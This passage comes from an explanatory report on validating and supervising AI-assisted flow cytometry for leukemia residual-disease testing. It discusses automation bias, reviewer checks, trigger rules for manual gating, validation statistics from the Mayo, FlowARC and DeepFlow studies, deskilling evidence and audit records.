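If seeing the AI's answer sways the reviewer's judgment, the obvious remedy is to withhold it until the reviewer has formed a view. Sánchez recommends that the clinician settle on a hypothesis first, then treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. This order also gives the laboratory an independent human answer to compare with the AI's.

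In flow cytometry, a complete unaided first read requires gating the file, which takes about 10 minutes and removes the reason for using the network. People are also bad at finding 20 cells in a million without help, so for very low levels of disease the unaided read would often be less reliable than an aided one.

A first opinion does not protect against an AI that makes the same mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same 28 participants for confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. Experts were more likely to follow the AI's estimate when it was close to their own mistaken one. Time pressure seemed to weaken this bias, although it increased reliance on the AI overall. Agreement with the AI also made participants more confident.

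In a CLL service, the technologist and the network are likely to make the same mistakes. The sample arrives with a request for CLL testing, the technologist expects CLL, and the network was trained only on CLL. If both miss a CD5-negative lymphoma, their agreement adds no information.

A compromise is to hide the labels for the first minute. The technologist opens the fixed B-cell plots without the AI's colors, records whether an abnormal population is visible, and then turns the labels on. This would probably have exposed the 400,000 mantle cells that Mayo's network labeled normal, because a population that large is visible without gating. It would not reveal a cluster of 20 cells, but the network is most useful for finding clusters that small. Nobody has tested this arrangement in flow cytometry. It would be easy to try, and the laboratory could count how often the first look found an abnormal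 population that the AI had labeled normal.

The hematopathologist can do the same by looking at the uncolored plots before reading the technologist's conclusion. Otherwise, the hematopathologist begins with two earlier answers instead of one.

### Showing the cells behind the verdict

Reviewers can catch a tool's errors more easily when it shows which cells led to its verdict than when it gives the verdict alone. FlowARC is an example. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed this three-stage model to detect B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia at diagnosis and as MRD.

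1. In the Audit stage, a neural network gives every B cell a probability of being leukemic.
2. In the Reorder stage, the software ranks the cells by that probability and keeps the top 7,500.
3. In the Classify stage, a second network uses those 7,500 cells to decide whether the sample contains leukemia.

The researchers had 1,681 samples from 333 patients. An expert hematopathologist marked the abnormal cells in 137 of the positive samples. The researchers used these to create synthetic samples with as few as 25 leukemic cells, so that the model could learn from low-level disease. The model's area under the curve was 0.991 on real patient samples.

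The published error rates are inconsistent. The stated sensitivity is 96.4% and the stated specificity is 98.7%, but the published counts (245 true positives, 225 true negatives, 4 false negatives and 6 false positives) give 98.4% and 97.4%. Overall accuracy is about 98% either way. The discrepancy matters more for missed leukemia, because the model missed 3.6% of positive samples according to the stated sensitivity but 1.6% according to the counts.

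The display matters because a count of marked cells alone can mislead the reviewer. In the single-cell results, the first network wrongly marked 341,424 of about 10.4 million normal B cells (3.3%) as leukemic. At that rate, a healthy sample with 100,000 B cells would have about 3,300 cells marked as leukemic. A reviewer given only that count might conclude that the patient had relapsed.

FlowARC colors each cell by its probability of being leukemic on the two-marker plots that hematopathologists already use. In the examples shown, true leukemia appears as a tight cluster on several plots, because cancer cells descended from one cell resemble one another. In false positives, the suspicious cells are scattered. The display can also reveal a false negative that a reviewer would have no reason to suspect from the verdict alone. In one sample that the model called normal, the few suspicious cells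 formed a tight cluster on the plot of CD34 against CD38.

The developers chose these examples to illustrate the display but did not measure how many errors reviewers catch with it. A tight cluster shows only that its cells are alike, and young B cells in a recovering marrow can form clusters too. FlowARC made most of its errors on samples where leukemic and regenerating cells overlapped or where leukemia made up less than 0.01%.

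The display also colors cancer cells as normal if the first network was not trained on that type of cancer and gives them a low probability of being cancerous. Reviewers therefore need at least one view that does not depend on the AI's estimate of which cells are cancerous.

Mayo's CCADDAS pipeline offers something close to this. It places similar cells near each other on a map, and the reviewer colors them by kappa and lambda. According to Chiu and colleagues, residual CLL then appears as a cluster of one color, while normal B cells appear as a mixture. The software still determines each cell's position on the map, but the colors show measured values. A lymphoma without CD5 should also appear in one color if the map separates it from normal B cells.

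Some tools add an explanation of the score. For FlowARC, low CD38, large cell size and high CD58 counted most toward a call of leukemia. Such explanations help developers check that the model has learned sensible features, but Sánchez warns that explanations calculated after a prediction can increase trust without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Even direct evidence does not guarantee a careful check. Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment could see which cells the AI had detected and still made the 38 harmful changes.

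### When the AI should hand over the case

A laboratory can require full manual gating whenever the AI is likely to be wrong. Low AI confidence alone won't identify all of these cases, because a network can classify a mantle cell lymphoma cell as a normal B cell with high confidence if that is the closest class it was trained on.

Seheult and colleagues propose better measures of uncertainty, such as running the same file several times with random parts of the network switched off, or training several networks separately and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, a person gates the file. These methods work best when unfamiliar cells make the answers differ. Networks trained on the same CLL patients may all make the same mistake.

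Another approach is to check whether the file resembles the training data. Mayo's drift monitor samples 10,000 random events from each file, compresses them into a simpler summary based on the training data, and measures how much is lost when it reconstructs them. A large loss means the file contains something unusual.

The monitor is not sensitive to small populations. A lymphoma that makes up 10% of a million events will contribute about 1,000 cells to the random sample. A cluster of 20 cells will contribute 0.2 on average, so the sample will usually contain none of them. A file without an alert may therefore still contain a low level of an unfamiliar cancer.

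Some of the best triggers need no calculation by the AI. If the patient's original CLL was atypical or lacked CD5, or the patient has had a new kind of treatment that changes B-cell markers, the laboratory knows before opening the file that the network is unreliable for that patient. FlowARC has a built-in trigger because its final stage cannot run on samples with fewer than 7,500 B cells, so a person has to judge these from the plots.

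The laboratory should choose triggers by checking how many of the AI's known errors they would have caught. A trigger that sends 10% of cases to manual gating but catches only 10% of the errors is no better than choosing cases at random. A confidence cutoff can also be too strict to be useful, as with the leukemia classifier that left at least 71% of cases unclassified.

### A second reader for negative cases

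Extra review is most valuable for negative results, because the first reviewer is least likely to notice those errors. When Mayo re-read 84 negative cases, it found one missed cancer. At about 888 negatives a year, the same rate would mean about 11 misses. One error is too few for a reliable estimate, and Mayo designed its sampling plan to show only that at least 95% of negatives are correct, which would still allow about 44 misses a year.

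The table compares the staff time for several extra checks, using Mayo's volumes and its average times of 4.2 minutes for an AI-assisted review and 10.5 minutes for manual gating. For comparison, the network saves about 158 hours a year.

| Extra check | Errors it is most likely to catch | Added hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on unlabeled plots in all 1,500 cases | Large populations that the AI labeled normal | 25 |
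| Manual gating instead of AI-assisted review in one case in ten | Errors in the kinds of case the triggers select | 16 |
| Second AI-assisted review of every negative | Populations that the first reviewer overlooked | 62 |
| Second review of every negative by manual gating | Errors shared by the AI and the first reviewer | 155 |

The last option would use up almost the entire saving. The third is feasible, but a second reader who sees the first reader's finished gates may just accept them. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. The second reader should at least start from the AI's uncorrected labels, without knowing what the first reader concluded.

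For most laboratories, it makes more sense to reserve independent manual gating for the negative results with the most at stake, such as those where the oncologist plans to stop treatment because of the result or where the patient's earlier cancer cells had unusual markers. Identifying the first group requires the oncologist to state the plan on the request form. This small change may catch more of the dangerous errors than re-reading cases at random.

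### Whether a faster review is still a check

Reports of AI speed often mix computing time with human working time. Salama and colleagues compared 15 to 20 minutes of manual analysis with about 12 seconds for the network, but the 12 seconds include no human review. The later figures of 10.5 and 4.2 minutes are more useful because both measure a technologist's time, though neither includes the hematopathologist's time.

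The 4.2-minute average comes from five technologists who timed themselves on 161 consecutive cases. Individual reviews took between 1 and 10.5 minutes. This wide range is mildly reassuring, since difficult files ought to take longer. The trend over time is also mildly reassuring. The average was 3.9 minutes when the network was introduced and slightly longer a year later, and growing complacency would probably have made the reviews shorter. But timing themselves may have made the technologists more careful.

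CCADDAS reduces the time much further, to 0.9 minutes in Mayo's 2026 comparison. In an earlier conference abstract on the same number of CLL specimens, Chiu and colleagues reported that the time fell from 11.6 minutes to 0.8. In a companion abstract on MRD in B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia, Seheult, Weybright and colleagues (2024) reported that it fell from 14.2 minutes to 1.05 in a similar test on 260 specimens. Smaller files account for part of the gain, averaging about 165,000 events in the CLL abstract.

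A review of less than a minute can be genuine if the software has done the searching and the remaining question is simple. Deciding whether one colored cluster is real may take only seconds. Such a short review is more concerning when no cluster stands out, because the reviewer has less time and fewer cells in which to notice that something is missing.

The early results give some reason for that concern. Analysis of the reduced files detected every CLL case in which disease made up at least 0.01% of cells, the threshold in US guidelines, and 17 of 21 cases below it. In the lymphoblastic leukemia test, Seheult, Weybright and colleagues also detected every case above the threshold and 28 of 32 below it. Together, the two analyses missed 8 of the 53 positive cases below the threshold, or 15%.

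Both abstracts conclude that the pipeline does not affect test performance. This is fair for disease above 0.01%, but Mayo's CLL test measures disease down to 0.002%. The abstracts also do not establish why the eight cases were missed. The software might have removed the cancer cells or scored them as normal, or the reader might have overlooked them. Removal is probably not the main cause, since the software kept a median of 100% of low-level cancer cells, but a few files could still have lost many of them. Giving the same readers the eight original files, and then the reduced files with no time limit, would help distinguish these explanations.

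The rate at which reviewers change the AI's answers is weak evidence that they are checking them. A technologist could reach a high correction rate by dismissing every scattered false positive within seconds, without ever looking at the cells labeled normal.

Better evidence would come from planted errors. The laboratory takes some files with known answers that the AI gets wrong and mixes them into the ordinary queue. It then compares how many errors reviewers catch with how long they spend. It needs to count false negatives separately and include small clusters and unfamiliar lymphomas among them. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted misses, their true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 planted misses, all caught.

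If the catch rate is the same for 1-minute and 4-minute reviews of equally difficult files, the faster review is good enough. If the rate is lower for shorter reviews, the point where it starts to fall is the laboratory's minimum review time. The laboratory should not set targets for cases per hour until it knows this minimum. The experiments on time pressure suggest that hurried experts rely more on the AI, and a long queue could have the same effect as a countdown.

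### Keeping the skill to disagree

All of these designs depend on a reviewer who can recognize a wrong gate, a skill that could fade if the AI draws nearly all the gates. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it, and in 22.4% of those performed without AI in the three months after.

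The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study compared two periods and did not assign anyone to use AI. In an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The endoscopists may have been more rushed as a result. Only 648 of the later procedures were done without AI, and those patients may have differed from the ones examined with it.

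A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

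The two studies are not directly comparable. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, which are easy to overlook, so it could have missed a decline in the ability to find them. Its results are also compatible with a modest loss of skill. Together, the studies suggest that skill loss is a plausible risk of unknown size. Gating a flow cytometry file is very different from watching a live video, and no comparable study exists for flow cytometry.

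General training in AI is unlikely to be enough. Das and Das recommend that hematopathologists learn data science and how to appraise AI output critically, and point to courses such as Pathology Informatics Essentials for Residents. But Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

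Training on the tool's own failures is more promising. Seheult and colleagues suggest teaching laboratory staff with the cases their network missed. A new reviewer could work through CD5-negative lymphomas, a mantle cell lymphoma labeled as normal, clusters close to the 20-event cutoff, and regenerating marrow that looks like leukemia. The exercise should include files the AI labeled correctly, or trainees will learn to distrust all of its labels.

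Competency tests can use the same kinds of file. CLIA already requires laboratories to assess testing staff at least twice in their first year and annually after that. A laboratory using AI should also assess whether staff can gate a file without help and correct a file that contains a known AI error. It should score false positives and false negatives separately, because someone who reliably dismisses stray events may still overlook a missing population.

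Regular unaided work also lets the laboratory keep working when the AI is off. If five technologists at a laboratory of Mayo's size gated one CLL case in ten by hand, each would do about 30 a year, and the extra time would total about 16 hours. No study shows whether 30 is enough, but the laboratory could increase the number if the annual test showed that their unaided accuracy was falling.

Trainees need more manual work than experienced staff. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, and their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. After the AI was removed, they were not significantly better than before they had used it. If the same is true of cytometry, a trainee who learns only by correcting AI gates may perform well with the AI but never learn to read a file without it.

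## Testing expert and AI together before clinical use

Before a laboratory starts using an AI tool, it has to validate the results after human review, because those are the results that reach patients. Patient safety depends on the reviewers as well as the network's accuracy, since reviewers can catch frequent mistakes, accept rare ones or change correct answers. The laboratory should also measure the AI-only results on the same files to see which errors the review removes, leaves or adds.

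The guidelines in *Evaluation of ML for Pathology* apply the same principle to any tool that supports a pathologist's decision. They call for measuring how much the tool changes pathologists' performance, instead of comparing the model's predictions with a pathologist's answers.

Testing only the AI is easier. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch validated a program that looks for prostate cancer on digital slides. A pathologist selected 318 slides, 104 of them malignant, and confirmed each diagnosis. The program gave every malignant slide a high or medium probability of cancer, and only two benign slides a high one. Pathologists there still read every slide, but the test could not show whether seeing the program's heat maps makes their diagnoses more accurate.

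Testing experts working with AI takes several readers as well as many cases. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which three pathologists looked for breast cancer in lymph nodes on 167 slides. Their average sensitivity was 81.2% alone and 93.2% with AI, but even this large difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### Rules and guidelines

CLIA requires a laboratory to establish how well its test performs, but Jansen Seheult, who led the Mayo validation, told CAP Today that it does not specify a sample size or study design. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024), a concept paper issued by the College of American Pathologists, is the most relevant guidance. Seheult is one of its authors.

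A paper summarized in CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2024) advises laboratories to assess the risks first, test with local data and a suitable reference standard, calculate the sample size, and study precision. It also covers how people interact with the tool, how the laboratory trains them and how it manages changes. Laboratories should verify an authorized model that they use unmodified by confirming the maker's claims, and validate a modified or in-house model by establishing its performance themselves.

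Albert gives stricter advice, that a laboratory should fully validate a tool even if the FDA has authorized it. The difference has little practical effect in flow cytometry for now, since no authorized AI tool for diagnosing blood cancer was available as of April 2026. The concept paper offers 15 recommendations, not formal guidelines, because its authors found too few published clinical validations to support guidelines. The College's AI committee planned to submit an implementation guide in 2026.

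### Intended use and cases

A validation study starts from the role statement, which already names the samples, the reviewer and what the reviewer may change. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends that laboratories also define the clinical decision and the measures of success before they train a model. For a CLL MRD test, the laboratory should score whether the result is positive, how much disease it reports, and whether the abnormal cells are CLL. The third measure is needed for files like the mantle cell case.

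Most of the cases should be consecutive, so that nobody can pick the easy ones. But consecutive cases include few rare diseases. Mayo's network missed five CD5-negative disorders in 874 routine cases, and at that rate about one in four runs of 240 consecutive cases would contain no such case. The laboratory should add a set of difficult cases from its archive, including CD5-negative lymphomas, mantle cell lymphoma, regenerating marrow and clusters close to the cutoff. It should report this set separately, because predictive values from a deliberately difficult mix are a poor guide to those in routine work.

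*Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, which covers lung cancer, similarly advises researchers to calculate the sample size in advance, include rare diseases and, if possible, have enough cases to analyze subgroups.

The number of patients matters as well as the number of files. The 166 positive specimens in the CCADDAS study by Chiu and colleagues came from 122 patients. Two samples from one patient often contain cancer cells with the same immunophenotype, so the second adds less information than a sample from another patient. Patients whose files were used to train the model should not appear in the test.

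### The reference diagnosis

The laboratory needs a reference answer to compare the results with, and the people who provide it should not see the AI's labels. Ideally, two experts independently gate each file by hand, and a third settles their differences. This takes more work than using one expert, but it shows how often two careful people disagree. If they agree on only 97% of files, the laboratory can hardly expect the AI-assisted result to agree with either of them more often.

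Expert gating can also be wrong. William Jeck, a pathologist at Duke University, told CAP Today how Duke might validate an algorithm for slides. The laboratory would compare the algorithm's output with the original diagnosis, and possibly with the diagnosis that emerged later, so that it would not penalize the algorithm for finding something the pathologist had missed. It would then have a pathologist interpret at least 60 cases using the algorithm and compare those interpretations with the same standard. Jeck called this a loose sketch, but it would measure both the algorithm alone and the pathologist using it. In CLL, sensitive molecular tests and the patient's later course could serve the same purpose as the later diagnosis.

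If the laboratory also wants to know whether AI-assisted review is better than manual analysis, the same technologists should read the files both ways. Half should start with the AI and half without it, so that practice doesn't favor one method. They also need a gap between the two readings so that they don't remember the cases. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (2021), a guideline on digital slides from the American Society for Clinical Pathology and the College of American Pathologists, recommends at least two weeks. It also recommends that laboratories investigate if the same pathologist's diagnoses on glass and on screen agree in fewer than 95% of cases.

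### Running silently beside routine work

Testing on archived files does not reveal every problem. In a silent run, the AI processes each new case as it arrives, but the staff who report the case do not see its output. The laboratory can then check whether files reach the software, whether it works with the current reagents, and whether it handles the kinds of samples left out of the archive. This is worth doing because performance can drop, as it did when Simonson and colleagues moved the classifier for ordering extra panels from archived to live cases.

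A purely silent run tests only the AI. To test the reviewed result, a second technologist must correct the AI's labels on a copy of the file without knowing what the first technologist reported. At Mayo's volume, 240 cases would take about eight weeks to arrive, and reviewing the copies would take about 17 hours in total.

Some disagreements will concern patients whose doctors are waiting for a result or have just acted on one, so the laboratory needs to settle them within days. A senior expert who does not know which answer came from which method should examine the file, order a further test if necessary, and correct the patient's report if the routine result was wrong.

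If the expert reviews only the cases where the two methods disagree, both methods look more accurate than they are. Each disagreement the expert resolves in favor of the AI-assisted result raises that method's measured accuracy, but nobody rechecks the cancers that both methods missed. The laboratory should also give the expert a random sample of the cases where the methods agree, and publish its accuracy figures from before and after the expert's review.

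### Mayo's 240 samples

Seheult and colleagues based the size of their study on two requirements. The first was an accuracy of at least 97.5% for positive and negative calls. The second was close agreement between the AI-assisted and manual percentages of disease. They planned to compare these percentages using Deming regression, which allows for error in both measurements. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1, and they would tolerate a deviation of 0.05. They needed 240 samples to meet the second requirement.

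The study used consecutive clinical samples, 189 of blood and 51 of bone marrow. A technologist gated each file by hand, and a member of the development team checked the result, which served as the reference standard. By that standard, 129 samples were positive and 111 were negative.

Seheult and colleagues published the counts for the reviewed result, but only the accuracy (90.4%) and negative predictive value (94.0%) for the AI-only result. The AI-only counts can be reconstructed because only one set of counts fits both figures.

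| | AI-only result | Reviewed result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive samples found | 123 of 129 | 129 of 129 |
| Negative samples called negative | 94 of 111 | 105 of 111 |
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| Sensitivity | 95.3% | 100% |
| Specificity | 84.7% | 94.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 94.0% | 100% |

Review reduced the errors from 23 to 6 and recovered all six positive samples that the network had missed, which is good evidence that the reviewers' contribution was important. The six remaining errors were all positive calls on samples that were negative by the manual reference. Some could be real CLL that the manual reading missed, and a molecular test on these samples might have shown which method was right.

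The measured amounts of disease agreed closely after review, with a correlation and slope of 0.99. The AI-only figures were 0.97 and 0.95, which would have just met the laboratory's limits for measuring the amount of disease, even though the network alone missed six positive patients. Samples with a lot of disease dominate a correlation like this, so it is never enough on its own to justify accepting a tool.

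A peer reviewer asked whether the method worked as well in marrow, where recovering normal cells complicate the analysis. In reply, Seheult and colleagues added separate results for each sample type. The method was correct on 49 of 51 marrow samples and 185 of 189 blood samples. The difference is small, but 51 marrow samples are too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy, since the 95% confidence interval for marrow runs from about 87% to 99%.

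### What 240 samples can prove

The observed accuracy of 97.5% has a 95% interval of about 94.6% to 98.9%, so the true accuracy could be two or three points below the laboratory's minimum.

Seheult and colleagues required only that the observed accuracy be "not significantly lower" than 97.5%, so a somewhat lower accuracy could still pass. With 240 samples, the study could have had up to 10 errors and passed with an accuracy of 95.8%. Under this rule, a laboratory can pass more easily by testing fewer samples. With 40 samples, it could make three errors and still pass, with an accuracy of only 92.5%.

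It is better to require the lower confidence bound to exceed a stated minimum. On that basis, the Mayo study supports a claim of at least 95% accuracy, which is respectable but lower than 97.5%.

The negative predictive value matters more, because a wrong negative is the error that later staff are least likely to notice. The laboratory required it to be above 97.5%, and all 105 negative calls were correct. If the true value were p, the chance of 105 correct calls in a row would be p multiplied by itself 105 times. The lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

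p = 0.05^(1/105) = 0.972, or 97.2%.

The observed 100% met the target, but the one-sided 95% lower bound fell just short of it. The bound would have met the target with 119 correct negative calls in a row, or with 188 negative calls if one was wrong. To show a negative predictive value of at least 99%, the laboratory would need 299 correct negative calls in a row.

These calculations help a laboratory decide how many negative cases to collect before it starts. They also assume that the manual reference is right.

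### Agreement between reviewers

A reviewed result depends on the reviewer, so Seheult and colleagues also tested whether their technologists agreed. They took 14 old cases, 10 positive and 4 negative, and made four copies of each file. They renamed and shuffled the copies, then mixed them in with the main study's files. Four technologists read all 56 files over two weeks, which gave 224 readings.

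For the positive cases, technologists agreed with each other and with their own repeated readings 98.75% of the time. Both figures correspond to one wrong reading out of 160. All 64 readings of negative cases were correct.

The design is worth copying because hidden duplicates show whether a reviewer is consistent, and disguised names make it harder to recognize a case. But the 224 readings came from fewer than 224 cases, and only four patients were negative, so the test provides almost no evidence of how the technologists would handle a negative sample with confusing normal cells. The laboratory required that the technologists not differ significantly, which is a hard criterion to fail with so few cases.

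In a separate test of the measured percentages, two operators analyzed six samples with less than 1% disease, each run three times on two cytometers, for 12 results per sample. Five samples met every limit. In the sixth, the spread of repeated measurements was 0.068 percentage points, exceeding the limit of 0.066.

The excess came from the two operators' disagreement over debris, which did not change the diagnosis, so the laboratory accepted the method. That was reasonable because the excess was so small. A laboratory should still decide before the study who may accept a failed limit and on what grounds, or it may find a reason to excuse any failure.

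### The detection limit

The laboratory then checked whether the AI-assisted method could still find CLL at 0.002%, or 20 cells in a million. One technologist reanalyzed saved files from the test's original validation, in which staff had diluted three positive samples to 0.02%, 0.002% and 0.001%. The technologist found CLL in all three samples at 0.002%, and the variation between repeats stayed below the laboratory's limit of 30%.

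Reusing the old files makes sense because the AI changes only the analysis, not the sample preparation. However, three repeats are too few to measure variation. In counts of 20 cells, chance alone would push the measured variation among three repeats above 30% about one time in six. Someone reading a dilution series may also expect to find cancer, so a stricter test would mix in files without cancer.

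A laboratory should also dilute at least some atypical cases, because low levels of unusual cells are the hardest for both the network and the reviewer to find. When Salama and colleagues developed the network, they added CLL cells from nine patients to normal samples. One patient's CLL cells had unusually bright CD20, and the low-count network classified all dilutions of them as negative, although the main network could detect the cells. Diluting only typical CLL would not have revealed this problem.

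### Why the AI looked better before launch

The AI-only result became less accurate each time the Mayo group tested it on more cases.

| Test of the AI-only result | Cases | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development study | 34 | 97% | 100% | 89% |
| Validation | 240 | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Routine use | 874 | about 80% | 97% | 59% |

The first drop may be due to chance. The development study had only nine negative samples, and Salama and colleagues reported its specificity with a 95% interval of 51.8% to 99.7%.

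The second drop is too large to be explained by chance. The network raised a false alarm on 17 of 111 negative samples in the validation (15%, with an interval of about 10% to 23%), but the rate was 41% in routine use. The share of positive cases was about 54% in both, so a change in that share cannot explain the drop either.

Before the validation, Seheult and colleagues had tuned the network to avoid missed cases, so the tuning does not explain why specificity fell afterward.

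The change in the reference standard is a more plausible explanation. The validation compared the network with manual gating, while routine use compared it with the technologist's corrected file. A technologist who knows that the network produces many false positives might dismiss faint but real populations. But this could explain the whole drop only if well over half of the dismissed calls were real CLL. In that case, the senior staff who re-read 84 negative cases would probably have found about 20 missed cancers, but they found one.

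The remaining explanation is a difference in the files themselves. The negative patients in routine use may have had more confusing normal cells, perhaps because of different treatments. New reagent lots or small changes in the cytometers may also have shifted the signals. Mayo's drift monitor found no systematic shift, but it is not sensitive to small populations. The laboratory could narrow down the cause by running the original 240 files through the current software. If the network made the same 23 errors, the cause would lie in the newer files.

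Whatever the cause, the validation understated how much the service would depend on its reviewers. A laboratory that expected to correct 15% of its negative cases would have had to correct almost three times as many. Running the system silently on a few hundred cases just before launch might have revealed this, because those cases would have come from the same period as the routine ones.

### DeepFlow at MD Anderson

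In a smaller study than Mayo's validation, Bazinet, Wang and colleagues tested DeepFlow, a commercial program for CLL MRD, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston (*Automated quantification of measurable residual disease in chronic lymphocytic leukemia*, 2023). They randomly selected 113 files, used 41 to train the software, and compared AI-assisted with manual results on the other 72.

The two methods agreed on positive or negative in 69 of 72 cases (96%). The 95% interval is about 88% to 99%, so the study cannot show whether DeepFlow is better or worse than Mayo's reviewed result.

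The measured amounts agreed much less well. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.7 on average, and individual differences ranged up to about tenfold in either direction around that average. A tenfold error could move a patient from 0.05% to 0.005%, below the 0.01% threshold in US guidelines. The correlation was 0.865, compared with 0.99 at Mayo. But Bazinet and colleagues expressed their differences on a logarithmic scale, where errors at low levels count as much as errors at high levels, while Mayo compared plain percentages. If the correlations also used different scales, the gap between them exaggerates the difference between the tools.

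Most of the disagreement came from patients with atypical CLL and patients with no normal B cells left. Without them, the average difference fell to a factor of about 1.2 and the range around it to about twofold. DeepFlow therefore measures typical CLL well, but these figures don't measure how it would perform in a clinic, because Bazinet and colleagues excluded those patients after seeing the results.

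A laboratory could use the finding by gating these patients' samples manually. It often knows from the original diagnosis that a CLL is atypical, and the technologist can see when normal B cells are missing. The laboratory would then have to validate that rule on new cases, including how reliably staff apply it.

### When to validate again

A validation applies to one combination of panel, cytometer, software and reviewers. The Mayo network uses the raw brightness of ten particular dyes. If the laboratory attaches a different dye to the CD20 antibody, the same cell produces different numbers, and the network may assign it to another class. A peer reviewer pointed out that any change to the antibody panel might require retraining and revalidating the whole system. When another reviewer asked for tests at an outside laboratory, Seheult and colleagues replied that they made no claim about how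 the network would perform elsewhere.

Commercial software has the same limitation. Lu and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University developed and validated a DeepFlow workflow specifically for their immune disorder panel. The AML model worked across laboratories with different panels, which suggests that future tools may transfer more easily. But *Research advances in the adjunctive diagnosis of acute myeloid leukemia* still reports few prospective or real-world validations in flow cytometry and describes reproducibility between centers as uncertain.

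A laboratory does not need to test another 240 samples after every change. *Validation of Assays Performed by Flow Cytometry* (2021), from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), covers changes to an existing test. *Flow cytometry assay modifications* (2024) builds on it by recommending which studies to repeat after each type of change, based partly on expert opinion.

Mayo treated the introduction of AI as a change to an existing test. For the newer CCADDAS pipeline, according to CAP Today, the laboratory checked negative, low-positive and high-positive samples against the original performance claims and repeated the precision and detection-limit studies. It also tested unusual immunophenotypes and examined the effects of incorrect cytometer voltages and reagent lot changes. Deliberately creating such faults is useful because it shows which ones a reviewer would notice.

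In an interview for *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), Nathan Silberman describes recommendations from the Digital Pathology Association. Laboratories should validate the slide scanner and the AI separately, so that they can tell which one caused a problem. When they add a scanner, they can compare the AI's results on the existing and new scanners instead of repeating the entire validation. A flow cytometry laboratory could do the same by running one set of samples on its old and new cytometers.

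Testing the expert and the AI separately does not replace testing the whole process. Under the College of American Pathologists' good practice statements for digital slides, summarized in *Digital pathology*, each laboratory should validate the entire system under conditions close to real use. In AI-assisted flow cytometry, that system includes the expert reviewer.

The table below is one way to match the amount of retesting to the change.

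| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New lot of the same antibody and dye | Cells appear slightly brighter or dimmer | Several positive and negative samples with both lots |
| Another cytometer of the same model | Its signals differ from those in the training data | The same samples on both cytometers, including low-level disease |
| New antibody, dye or type of cytometer | The inputs no longer match the training data | The full validation, usually after retraining |
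| New version of the AI | New errors replace old ones | The saved validation files, then new cases |
| New display or a different reviewer | People catch fewer of the same AI errors | Reviewers' performance on files with known AI errors |
| New treatment or group of patients | Unfamiliar normal or cancer cells appear | Cases from that group |
| Another laboratory | Any of the above | The full validation with local samples and staff |

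Laboratories are most likely to overlook a change of display or reviewer, because the software's own accuracy stays the same. For example, if technologists corrected the software's labels during validation but the laboratory later asks physicians to sign from a PDF, it has no evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

A laboratory can use saved validation files to check a new version quickly, but the files lose their value if developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on them. The laboratory should keep some files away from the developers and add new cases each time it checks a version.

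A laboratory using commercial software also has to know when a new version arrives and what to check. The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI* describes the College's request that the FDA make manufacturers include a verification process in their labeling, with target figures that clearly relate to clinical performance. Before signing a contract, a laboratory can ask for this process and the target figures, along with the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

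## Recording what the AI proposed and what the expert decided

Once the tool is in routine use, the laboratory needs a record of each case that keeps the AI's work separate from the reviewer's. An inspector, a lawyer or a new laboratory director should be able to work out what happened to a patient's file without asking anyone who was there. For that, the record has to include:

- the raw file, with the cytometer and reagent lots that produced it
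- the model and software version that labeled it
- the AI's labels exactly as the software produced them
- every later change to the labels, with the person and the time
- the reason for any change that altered the result
- the name of the person who signed the report

### Why the corrected file is not enough

The AI's own labels are the easiest of these to lose, because a technologist who corrects them and saves the file may overwrite them. Suppose a saved file contains 25 CLL events. The file looks the same whether the network marked those 25, marked 300 and the technologist dismissed 275, or marked none and the technologist found all 25 among the normal cells. In the last case the network missed a cancer, but nobody could tell from the corrected file.

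Running the network again on the raw file can recover the labels, but only if the laboratory kept the exact version of the network, its settings and the script that prepares the data. Even then, the new labels may differ from those the technologist saw. For example, if someone originally used an old version by mistake, rerunning the intended version would not reveal the mistake.

The labels take up very little storage. Mayo's network has 14 classes, so one byte per event is enough. The labels for a file of 1.2 million events take up 1.2 megabytes, or less than 2 gigabytes a year for 1,500 cases. The raw files need about 94 gigabytes a year at four bytes per measurement. If the software discards events before review, as CCADDAS does, the laboratory should keep the full file and a list of the discarded events, since they could include cells from a missed cancer.

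A file with no corrections is also ambiguous. The technologist may have checked every population and agreed with the AI, or may have saved the file without looking. The technologist should record "no change" as a decision. The software can also log which plots the technologist opened, although opening a plot doesn't prove that anyone studied it.

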